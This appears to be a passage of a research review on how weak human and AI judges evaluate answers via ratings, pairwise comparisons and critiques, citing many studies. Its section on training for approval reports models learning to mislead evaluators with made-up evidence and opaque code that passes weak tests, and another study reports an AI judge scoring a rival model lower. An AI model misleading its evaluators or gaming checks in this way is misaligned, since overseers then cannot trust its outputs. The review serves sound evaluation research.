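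Single scores often failed because too many solutions got the top mark. In one example, the model gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only 4 of the 16 were correct. It ended up with a solution that passed the sample tests but was too slow on large inputs. When it compared solutions side by side, it identified some that used a faster method and chose one of those. Like the pupils who could order fractions but not rate them, the model could identify the better method but did not reflect it in its scores.

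Other AI judges have been much less accurate when comparing code. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested a range of judging methods on software tasks. The best method was about 65% accurate when comparing translations of code between programming languages, and at most about 50% accurate on newly written code. When the order of the two answers was reversed, the most accurate methods picked the same answer less than 25% of the time. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

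A judge's preference for the first answer shown can ruin single labels without changing how models rank. If a developer shows each model's answers first half the time, the preference helps every model equally and averages out of the ranking. But a particular label may still reflect only which answer came first, and such errors are unlikely to average out when a reward model is trained on few labels per answer.

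### When every answer is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in strength, so adding 10 to every model's strength leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If every model got every question wrong, the comparisons would still produce a ranking, and the top-ranked model might be the one whose wrong answers were most neatly presented. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that comparisons can't detect such collective failure.

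Direct verdicts could in principle reveal low accuracy, because the judge can reject every answer. But a weak judge may accept most of them anyway. gemma-3-27b-it accepted more than 90% of attempted answers from a group of models, the best of which was right only 54% of the time. Its verdicts would have ranked the models reasonably well but greatly overstated their accuracy. To measure actual accuracy, a developer needs a reference point other than the judge's opinion, such as answers of known quality.

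### Evidence from people

A search found no studies that had people both compare and score the same answers while varying how well they could solve the task. The calculus experiment described earlier included novices, but nobody gave scores. So it is unknown whether the pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where comparing helped only on the task it could hardly do, also holds for people.

The closest study to this question, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used qualified judges. It recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a summary of a credit agreement. An AI model wrote the answers and was instructed to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers compared answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others they scored each answer with a rubric, an expert-written list of criteria worth points.

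A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, while the order implied by two rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. When the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.15.

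Averaging much less accurate labels would produce a correlation this high. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons put 91% of these pairs in the intended order. Someone who saw only the 0.91 might greatly overestimate the reliability of a lawyer's single choice.

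Comparisons matched the intended order more often than rubric scores at every level of experience, but the gap was not largest for the least experienced. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice matched it 74% of the time when comparing and 56% when scoring. For those with twenty years or more, the figures were 56% and 51%. Experience is a poor measure of the ability to do these tasks, since every participant was qualified and could skip tasks outside their expertise. The most senior lawyers may also have cared about things that the instructions to the AI model didn't vary.

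The intended order is an uncertain standard, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further judgements. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so the drop may not be purely a bias towards length.

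## How surface features and persuasive answers distort each format

On the benchmarks in the previous section, the cues that swayed weak judges happened to favour the more accurate models. Those cues stop indicating accuracy if a system writes confidently whether or not it is right, which can happen because someone asked for confident prose or because training rewarded it.

### Judging by what is visible

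An annotator who can't tell whether the quantity in Lemma 9 can be zero still has to give a label. She has noticed that Proof B has clear headings and a confident tone, so these impressions decide her answer, perhaps without her realizing it. Findeis and colleagues cite work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo in which an assertive tone skewed people's judgments of how many factual errors an answer contained. If tone changes what an annotator believes about correctness, telling her to ignore style won't help much.

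Seeing two proofs side by side makes differences in style easier to notice. If Proof B has headings and Proof A doesn't, the annotator sees that at once, while a division by zero is nearly as hard to spot as when she reads one proof alone. If she scored only Proof A, she might never think about headings, but she would also lose useful hints from the comparison, such as a condition that A states and B leaves out.

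Scores also hide small biases because they are coarse. Suppose two proofs are equally good, but confident prose raises the annotator's impression of one by 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. If she compares them without random error, she always picks the confident one. If she scores them in whole numbers, and her impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, the extra 0.3 changes the score only 30% of the time, and otherwise the proofs tie. But the confident proof's average score over many annotators is still 0.3 higher, so the bias reappears when a developer pools the scores.

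### Adding a confident tone on purpose

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how such cues affect AI judges. They rewrote answers to be more assertive, more prolix (dense and academic) or more sycophantic (polite and flattering), without changing the content. One original answer said that 15 people had boarded a bus, when the correct number was 38. The assertive version called it "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded.

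The answers came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chat models. The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. After each judge evaluated the original pair, the researchers had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. In the comparison format, the judge saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. In the rating format, it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

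The researchers built a second dataset of 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They paired an answer that followed every rule with a rewritten version that also did, and told the judges to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was always a tie.

| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring |
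| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, judges reversed their verdicts about 35% of the time when comparing answers and 9% when scoring them. All three styles had nearly the same effect, and large judges were no more resistant than small ones.

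A judge that gave every answer the same score would never flip, so a low flip rate could just mean that the scores carry little information. To test this, the researchers made some answers break one, two or three of the formatting rules. In both formats, judges usually identified the better answer, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers also made the worse answer assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, mostly where that answer broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores therefore did track quality, but these judges could check the rules. If a judge can't see what is wrong with an answer, its scores may be unaffected by the flaw as well as by the tone.

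On MT-Bench, the researchers measured how far the judge moved from its first verdict, not whether that verdict was right, so a flip isn't necessarily a mistake. They describe no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some flips may have come from o3-mini improving a weak model's clumsy prose. They also leave to future work any test of judges that reason at length before answering.

They advise using scores for tasks such as following instructions or checking correctness, and avoiding binary choices when the answers are close in quality, because a comparison exaggerates small gaps. This is good advice if the judge can check the criterion, but it is riskier on hard tasks. On exam questions, phi-4's direct verdicts ranked models no better than chance, while its comparisons ranked them well.

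Another weakness of rankings is that the order of two answers can depend on what else is ranked with them. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the order of the other two changed. It should not have, but it reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last and in 14% to 17% when it came first. An annotator's order for Proofs A and B could likewise depend on which third proof she read with them.

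### From single judgements to model rankings

Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style barely changed the rankings of models, even with weak judges, which seems to conflict with these results. This is partly because a flip is a change in a single judgement, while a model ranking pools thousands of judgements, and a cue that helps every model equally cancels out in the ranking.

A judge's scores can look good when pooled across prompts even if the judge chooses badly between answers to individual prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an AI judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When the judge picked the best of four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts,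 which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

But pooling alone doesn't protect a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues also combined their judges' verdicts into Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry strengths, and then made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive. All three models climbed considerably under comparisons, while the changes under scoring were smaller. However, scoring had ranked GPT-4 among the bottom three in a field that included the much weaker Alpaca-13B, so its ranking was more stable but not clearly more accurate.

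The more important difference between the studies is which models have the cue. Remeli and Hardt studied cues as they occurred, whereas Tripathi and colleagues gave the attractive tone only to models at the bottom. With that design, each additional judgement makes the error in the ranking more certain.

People's votes also vary with presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. They estimated how an answer's odds of winning varied with its presentation, after allowing for which model wrote it. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The figure was 17% for a more varied vocabulary and 8% for greater length.

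An 11% increase in the odds is barely noticeable in one vote, since it raises a 50% chance to 52.6%. But if two models were equally good and one consistently used that much more bold text, about 1,400 votes between them would typically give it a statistically significant lead.

Correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. That is a much bigger change than Remeli and Hardt found, perhaps because their judges were looking for the right answer to each question, while Compar:IA voters say what they prefer. Many of the 116 models probably also have similar ratings, so a small correction can move a model many places. The ratings before and after correction still correlated at 0.93.

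The corrected ranking wasn't clearly better. Across 38 models, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. The index combines many benchmark results and uses no votes from Compar:IA. Bold text may have swayed the voters, or better models may use more of it because they organise their answers better. In the second case, correcting for bold text removes some of the evidence of quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed, as the rewriting experiment did for AI judges.

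Bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one message but by only 3% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people rely less on formatting once they have read more. But users chose whether to continue, so the people and questions in the two groups may differ.

### Giving the judge a way to check

A developer can give the judge better evidence instead of correcting for surface features afterwards. Findeis and colleagues argued that even comparisons are difficult for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, and built an AI judge with tools for all three. A model first selects the tools that suit the answers. One tool splits a text into separate claims and searches the web for each, another runs code, and a third uses code to check calculations. The judge then uses the results to compare the two answers. If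 no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge compares them.

The table shows how often judges picked the better answer with and without this system. Under the simple prompt, judges only had to say which answer was better, while under the detailed one they also had to write their own answer first.

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
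| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

Tools helped most with programming, where every judge without them did worse than chance. Each pair contained a correct solution from the dataset and a wrong one by GPT-4, and the judges more often chose the wrong one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges favour text that resembles their own output. Running the programs gave the judges evidence that didn't depend on style.

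The detailed prompt alone gave most of the improvement on factual answers. A judge that has written its own answer can check the others against it, but this only helps if the judge knows the facts.

The tools did not help everywhere. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, judges with tools picked the correct solution only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. GPT-4o also decided what to calculate, so it may have repeated its original mistake in code. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already more than 97% accurate, the system lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, possibly because running the code introduced new errors. On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by about 2 points at most. Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the rest of the system brought no notable improvement.

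The experiment used only comparisons, so it can't show whether tools would improve scores more than they improve comparisons. But the tools examined each answer separately before the comparison. For a program that either works or doesn't, most of the useful information probably came from those checks.

### Training a system on approval

The rewriting experiment added cues by hand, but a system can also learn them if training rewards whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of that period. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests.

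In the table, an error is any wrong judgement by these evaluators. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
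| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. On stories, the trained model made up or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly. Its programs were harder to read and could be wrong yet pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, so less effort doesn't seem to explain their extra errors.

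These evaluators gave pointwise ratings. They saw one output and stated their confidence that it was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. The general reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which are pairwise comparisons. So a system trained to win comparisons also fooled people who rated one answer at a time. This is a reason to doubt that the low flip rate for scores means they protect against persuasion in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether evaluators would have been fooled less often if they had compared outputs or given more detailed feedback.

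The programming model's reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The model never trained on human judgements, but its reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that training had cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), although the stories average about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right, which left the model no way to learn to be correct.

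Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to depend on several details of the setup. The original work's first author told them that the reward models lacked the story by design, because human judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen all of it either.

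They didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, the task-specific reward or the programming training. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. So their work doesn't show whether ordinary training caused the rise from 31.3% to 45.7%.

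The human data are still useful because people did accept more wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people with little time are easy to mislead than of how often normal training produces systems that mislead them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired annotators.

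### Which distortions average out

Random errors average out under every format, and so does a preference for the first answer if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But averaging the two verdicts hides which pairs the judge can't resolve. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, therefore lists separately the pairs where the AI judge changes its verdict with the order or calls a tie. On a hard task, a long list of such pairs would suggest to a developer that the judge is mostly guessing. A short list wouldn't prove that the judge can tell which answer is better, since a judge that always picks the more confident answer is also consistent.

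Having the same judge assess both answers cancels out the judge's general strictness, but not a bias against one system. *K-Bench* (2026) used three AI judges to score AI systems' work on scientific tasks. The strictest put 61% of its scores below the acceptable level, and the most lenient put 39% there. To remove this difference, the researchers compared two systems' scores from the same judge on the same task, and found that gpt-5.6-sol led claude-opus-5 by 0.42 points on average. However, gpt-5.6-sol was also one of the judges, and it scored claude-opus-5 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. If it was otherwise no stricter than they were and gave a third of the scores, its low scores for claude-opus-5 would add 0.6 points to the average lead, more than the 0.42 observed. The researchers say the result needs checking with neutral judges only.

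Using more judges from different families would dilute this kind of bias, but not a bias that nearly every judge shares, such as a preference for confident prose. If only some answers are confident, they gain in both ratings and comparisons, and collecting more labels makes their lead more certain. If training makes every answer equally confident, confidence no longer affects which one wins a comparison, but it still inflates every rating, and averaging more ratings would not correct this.

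## Critiques written by someone who cannot solve the task

An annotator who rates or compares answers has to give an overall verdict, even if she understood only part of what she read. In a critique, she can write down the one thing she noticed without judging the rest. This might suit someone who can't solve the task, as long as what she noticed is useful.

### Less than a verdict, on one condition

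The annotator who can't follow Proof B might still ask whether the length of v in Lemma 9 can be zero. The system that wrote the proof can then check, find that it can be, and try to handle the missing case. Her question can improve the proof even though she couldn't say whether the proof or that step was right.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument for AI models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They say a weak critic doesn't have to solve the task, find every error or plan the revision. It can point out that a condition seems to be missing or that a boundary case needs checking, and the stronger model can use its own knowledge to do the rest. The critiques that Wen and colleagues studied required more of the critic, because they included its own final answer.

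The condition is that the critique must not mislead. Suppose a system gets a share a of its answers right, and that critiques lead it to fix a share g of its wrong answers and to spoil a share h of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)g − ah

This is positive only if g/h is greater than a/(1 − a). If a system is right half the time, critiques help when they fix wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, the first rate has to be more than nine times the second, so the same critic could help a mediocre system and harm a good one.

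A critic who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will criticise both. It probably matters how she words her doubts. If she asks whether v can be zero, the system can explain why it can't and leave a sound proof unchanged, but if she says that Lemma 9 is wrong, the system may "repair" a correct step. Asking only works if the system keeps a right answer when it is questioned. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones.

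### How a critique becomes training

A critique of one proof improves that proof, but to improve the model's later proofs without critiquing each one, a developer has to train the model. Usually, the model answers a question, receives a critique and revises its answer, and the developer then trains it to give the better answer on its first attempt.

The obvious approach, rewarding the model for both its first answer and its revision, may teach it to use critiques well without improving its first answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this on several tasks in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* and proposed two alternatives.

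Song and colleagues call the first one self distillation. The model writes its revision with the critique in view, and training then makes that revision more likely as a response to the question alone. Each revision is weighted by its reward minus a baseline. Suppose two of the model's eight first answers are right, and all eight revisions are right. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, every revision gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. This would happen often with good critiques, since eight revisions that each have a 95% chance of being right are all right 66% of the time. They therefore use the average reward of the first answers, which is 0.25 in this example, so each correct revision gets a weight of +0.75.

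The second method, feedback modeling, adds to ordinary training on rewards by also training the model to predict the critique its answer received. A wrong answer earns a reward of zero, which doesn't show what went wrong, but the model can learn from every word of the critique. This helps most on tasks the model almost never solves. Before training, the model solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would have needed about 1,000 attempts to get one right.

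The table shows how well the trained model did on its first answer, without any critique. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for LitBench, a creative writing test scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards for first answer and revision | Self distillation | Feedback modeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
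| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods outperformed training on rewards alone, by a wide margin on the puzzles and a small one in mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques speed up learning most when the test questions closely resemble the training questions. Their complaint about the obvious approach does not hold on Binary Matrix, where that approach reached 95%.

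To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the model evidently learned something from the explanations beyond the verdict.

However, the critic in these experiments was Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters as the model it criticised, Llama-3.1-8B. For the puzzles and the mathematics, the rewards also depended on known correct answers. The experiments are good evidence that a developer can train a model on competent critiques, but they don't test whether a critic who can't solve the task could write such critiques.

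### Keeping the wording

A developer can also turn each critique into a score and train on that, but different critiques can get the same score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos", which might both become 0.8. The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but the score doesn't show which change is needed.

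Their alternative involves no revision. They put each critique in front of the question and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The model gradually learns which kinds of answer attract which critiques. Later, a user puts a favourable critique in front of a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to earn it. In theory, the probability of answer o to question x, given critique c, becomes

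P(o | x, c) ∝ P(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the critic calls A "correct and clear" 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. With "correct and clear" in front of the question, the weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, so the model gives answer B 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 69% of the time.

The model learned what the critiques meant. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of the problems when given a positive critique and 17.1% when given a negative one. In the main test, its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage of training, and to 38.7% after a second stage in which it wrote new answers and received new critiques of them. Standard training on scores from the same critic, GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%.

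The method therefore matched training on scores, and keeping the wording gave no clear advantage. This may be because a score captures well enough whether a mathematics answer is right or wrong. The example of the two critiques fits essays and research reports better, since they can fail in more ways, but the main tests didn't include any such work.

Luo and colleagues also tried critiques written in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic", instead of a professional reviewer. Accuracy was 32.8% with the user's style and 35.3% with the reviewer's, both well above the 27.0% before training. This is encouraging for annotators who can only give a vague impression. But GPT-5-nano wrote both versions in a single response, so the casual critiques may have sounded less expert without being less accurate. Luo and colleagues say the feedback only has to be "non-deceptive",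 which is close to Jin and colleagues' condition, but an honest critic who can't solve the task may still mislead.

Critiques of surface features can destabilise this kind of training. When the favourable critiques praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, which received more praise for being concise. Its answers kept shrinking and the training became unstable. The researchers fixed this by removing every critique that mentioned length.

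Luo and colleagues used known answers in their first stage, although they present the method as needing no answer checking or data filtering. They dropped every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question.

### A weaker critic

Jin and colleagues tested critics that were smaller than the models they criticised. The larger model answered, the smaller one wrote a critique, and the larger model revised its answer. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Neither model in each pair received any training at this stage.

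The researchers measured accuracy by pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is correct. They also tested how much the quality of the critique mattered by reusing one critique per question for all k first answers. They used either the "best" critique, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one (if there was one), the "worst", which had turned a right answer into a wrong one, or one picked at random.

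| Test | Attempts | No critique | New critique each time | Best critique reused | Random critique reused | Worst critique reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.51% | 51.99% | 51.52% | 51.99% | 51.52% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 74.75% | 77.27% | 80.30% | 72.22% | 68.18% |
| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.84% | 90.40% | 92.42% | 87.37% | 83.33% |
| IFEval | 1 | 61.61% | 72.11% | 73.81% | 71.29% | 68.29% |
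| IFEval | 16 | 77.82% | 90.76% | 90.94% | 88.54% | 87.99% |
| AIME | 1 | 71.67% | 75.00% | – | – | – |
| AIME | 16 | 86.67% | 90.00% | – | – | – |

With new critiques, the strong model did better on all three tests. On AIME, the critic solved only 40% of the problems on its own, so it counts as a weak judge here. On GPQA, the worst critiques left the model slightly below its score without critiques at 16 attempts and more than 6 points below it at four.

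Jin and colleagues conclude that weak critics are useful and that the quality of the critique is central. The GPQA results at four or more attempts support the conclusion about quality fairly well. The conclusion that weak critics are useful depends on what else could have produced the gains.

### A second look

A model that receives a critique also gets a chance to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with unrevised ones but did not test revision without a critique, so their results can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of revising.

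This matters most for IFEval, which has the largest gain. The question itself contains the instructions, so rereading it could reveal one that the model missed. Even the worst critiques raised accuracy from 61.61% to 68.29%, as we would expect if much of the benefit came from trying again. Jin and colleagues also don't report how well Phi-4-mini follows instructions on its own, so it may not have been the weaker model on this task.

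The figures for one attempt are also puzzling. The researchers say they chose the best, random and worst critiques from the first k attempts. With one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the three columns should differ only by chance, but on IFEval they range from 68.29% to 73.81%. Either the researchers selected critiques in a different way than they describe, or these figures can vary by several points through chance alone.

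*CritICL* (2026) collects critiques of a small model's typical mistakes and shows a larger model the ones that match the kind of mistake a question tends to lead to. In the control conditions, generic critiques gave an average accuracy of 57.7% over four benchmarks, and the small model's wrong answers without any critique gave 57.3%. Matched critiques did better than both. So a critique may have to fit the problem to help much more than seeing a mistake does. The result doesn't show that the critic can be weak, because a GPT model apparently wrote the critiques.

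### What pass@k hides

On GPQA Diamond, the critiques raised single-attempt accuracy by about 1.5 points, or three of the 198 questions. Even if they had fixed three answers and spoiled none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. On AIME, the single-attempt gain was two problems out of 60.

The gain of 6.6 points at 16 attempts is less impressive than it looks, because GPQA questions have four options. Someone who picks an option at random has a 25% chance of being right in one attempt and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 (1 − 0.75<sup>16</sup>). So if critiques made Phi-4 vary its answers more, pass@16 would rise even if the changes were no better than chance.

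The results at one attempt are compatible with this. By the earlier formula, a gain of 1.5 points could mean that critiques fixed 3% of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, or that they fixed 23% and spoiled almost 20%. In the second case, the critic would be changing answers almost at random, with a slight tendency to improve them, and the final answers would vary considerably over 16 attempts. Variety may also explain why new critiques led to a higher pass@16 than a random critique used 16 times, although the random ones were no worse on average.

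This objection applies less to IFEval, because a random response rarely satisfies a set of instructions and most of the gain already appeared with one attempt. One revised answer (72.11%) scored about as well as the best of four unrevised answers (72.33%), even though the strong model writes only two answers to produce a revision.

Using pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. An annotator who can neither solve the task nor check an answer may get little use from 16 attempts, even if one is correct. When Zhou and colleagues had a model choose among its own programs, even the model often missed a correct one.

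### Training on a weak critic's remarks

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong models on the critiques. Each model answered each question eight times, the weak critic commented on each answer, and the model revised. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance and usefulness. They then trained the model, without the critique, to match the probabilities it had given to each word when it could see the critique. After each round, the model wrote new answers with new mistakes, and the critic commented on those.

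On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. The gain was less stable on 121 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set, where Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy started at 38.22%, peaked at 42.67% in the sixth of ten rounds, and was down to 39.26% in the last. Jin and colleagues report the peak, which overstates the gain because they chose the best round by its accuracy on the test questions.

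They also report that pass@8 rose from 70.25% to 76.86% by the last round, when average accuracy had almost returned to its starting value. Picking options at random would give a pass@8 of 90%, so a rise in pass@8 on these questions is weak evidence of greater scientific knowledge.

A greater difficulty for hard tasks is that the filter used the correct answers. A developer who has those can train the model on them directly, without a critic. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives an idea of how much a weaker model adds in that case. The weaker model revised answers using critiques that contained the correct answer, and a stronger model learned from the revisions. The stronger model averaged 65.55%, compared with 63.75% when trained on rewards alone.

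If nobody knows the correct answers, only the check for relevance and usefulness remains. A critique that calls for an unnecessary case in a correct proof could well pass that check, since it is specific, on topic and easy to act on. The developer would then train the model on some of the misleading critiques the filter was meant to remove. Jin and colleagues leave better ways of estimating critique quality to future work, and the method depends on them for hard tasks.

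### How consistent critiques are

Annotators who choose different proofs in a comparison contradict each other, but two different critiques of the same proof may both be right, because one annotator noticed a problem in Lemma 9 and the other noticed a missing definition. Researchers therefore measure how much critiques overlap. Most of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, where reviewers usually know the field and so are better placed to critique the work than an annotator who can't follow it.

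Reviewers of the same paper overlap very little in the issues they raise. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a paper's reviewers together raised 27 distinct issues on average, about five each, and 81% of the issues each appeared in only one review. One reviewer covered 20% of the issues, three covered 48% and six covered 83%.

The list was far from complete. The researchers estimated how many issues further reviewers would have raised by comparing the number of issues that only one reviewer raised with the number that two raised. If reviewers rarely raise the same issue, many more issues are probably still unseen. By this estimate, one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that the whole pool of reviewers would raise, and a committee of three or four raises 18%.

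Annotators' choices between two answers would be nearly useless if they were this inconsistent. Low overlap is less of a problem for critiques, because a second critic who notices different things adds more than one who repeats the first. But the figures include every issue a reviewer raised, valid or not, so an issue raised by only one reviewer in seven could be a real flaw that the other six missed or a misunderstanding.

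High overlap isn't always a good sign either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that three AI reviewers of the same paper tended to make much the same criticisms, so the second and third often added little. AI critics that notice the same problems probably also miss the same ones. Vague remarks can also raise the overlap. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one broad sentence of praise from an AI model matched six separate strengths listed by human reviewers. The researchers therefore counted only weaknesses, which are usually more specific.

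A critique may also fail to match the score its writer gives. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, looked at one paper that the machine learning conference ICLR 2025 had rejected. They gave ChatGPT 5.1 the four reviewers' critiques without the scores and asked it to infer each score.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
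| Reviewer's own score | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Score inferred from the critique | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

On this scale, 3 is a clear rejection, 6 is just above the threshold for acceptance and 8 is a clear acceptance. The first reviewer rejected the paper, but ChatGPT read the reviewer's critique as mildly favourable.

The reviewer may have had doubts they left out of the critique, or may have given the faults more weight than the wording suggests. The scores also date from after the rebuttal, so a reviewer could have changed a score without rewriting the critique. But part of the mismatch may come from ChatGPT. In another part of the study, ChatGPT wrote its own critique of the paper. Four researchers who scored the paper from that critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while ChatGPT gave it 8. If ChatGPT usually scores papers that much higher than people do, it would also tend to infer scores above the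 reviewers' own. With a single paper, we can't tell these explanations apart.

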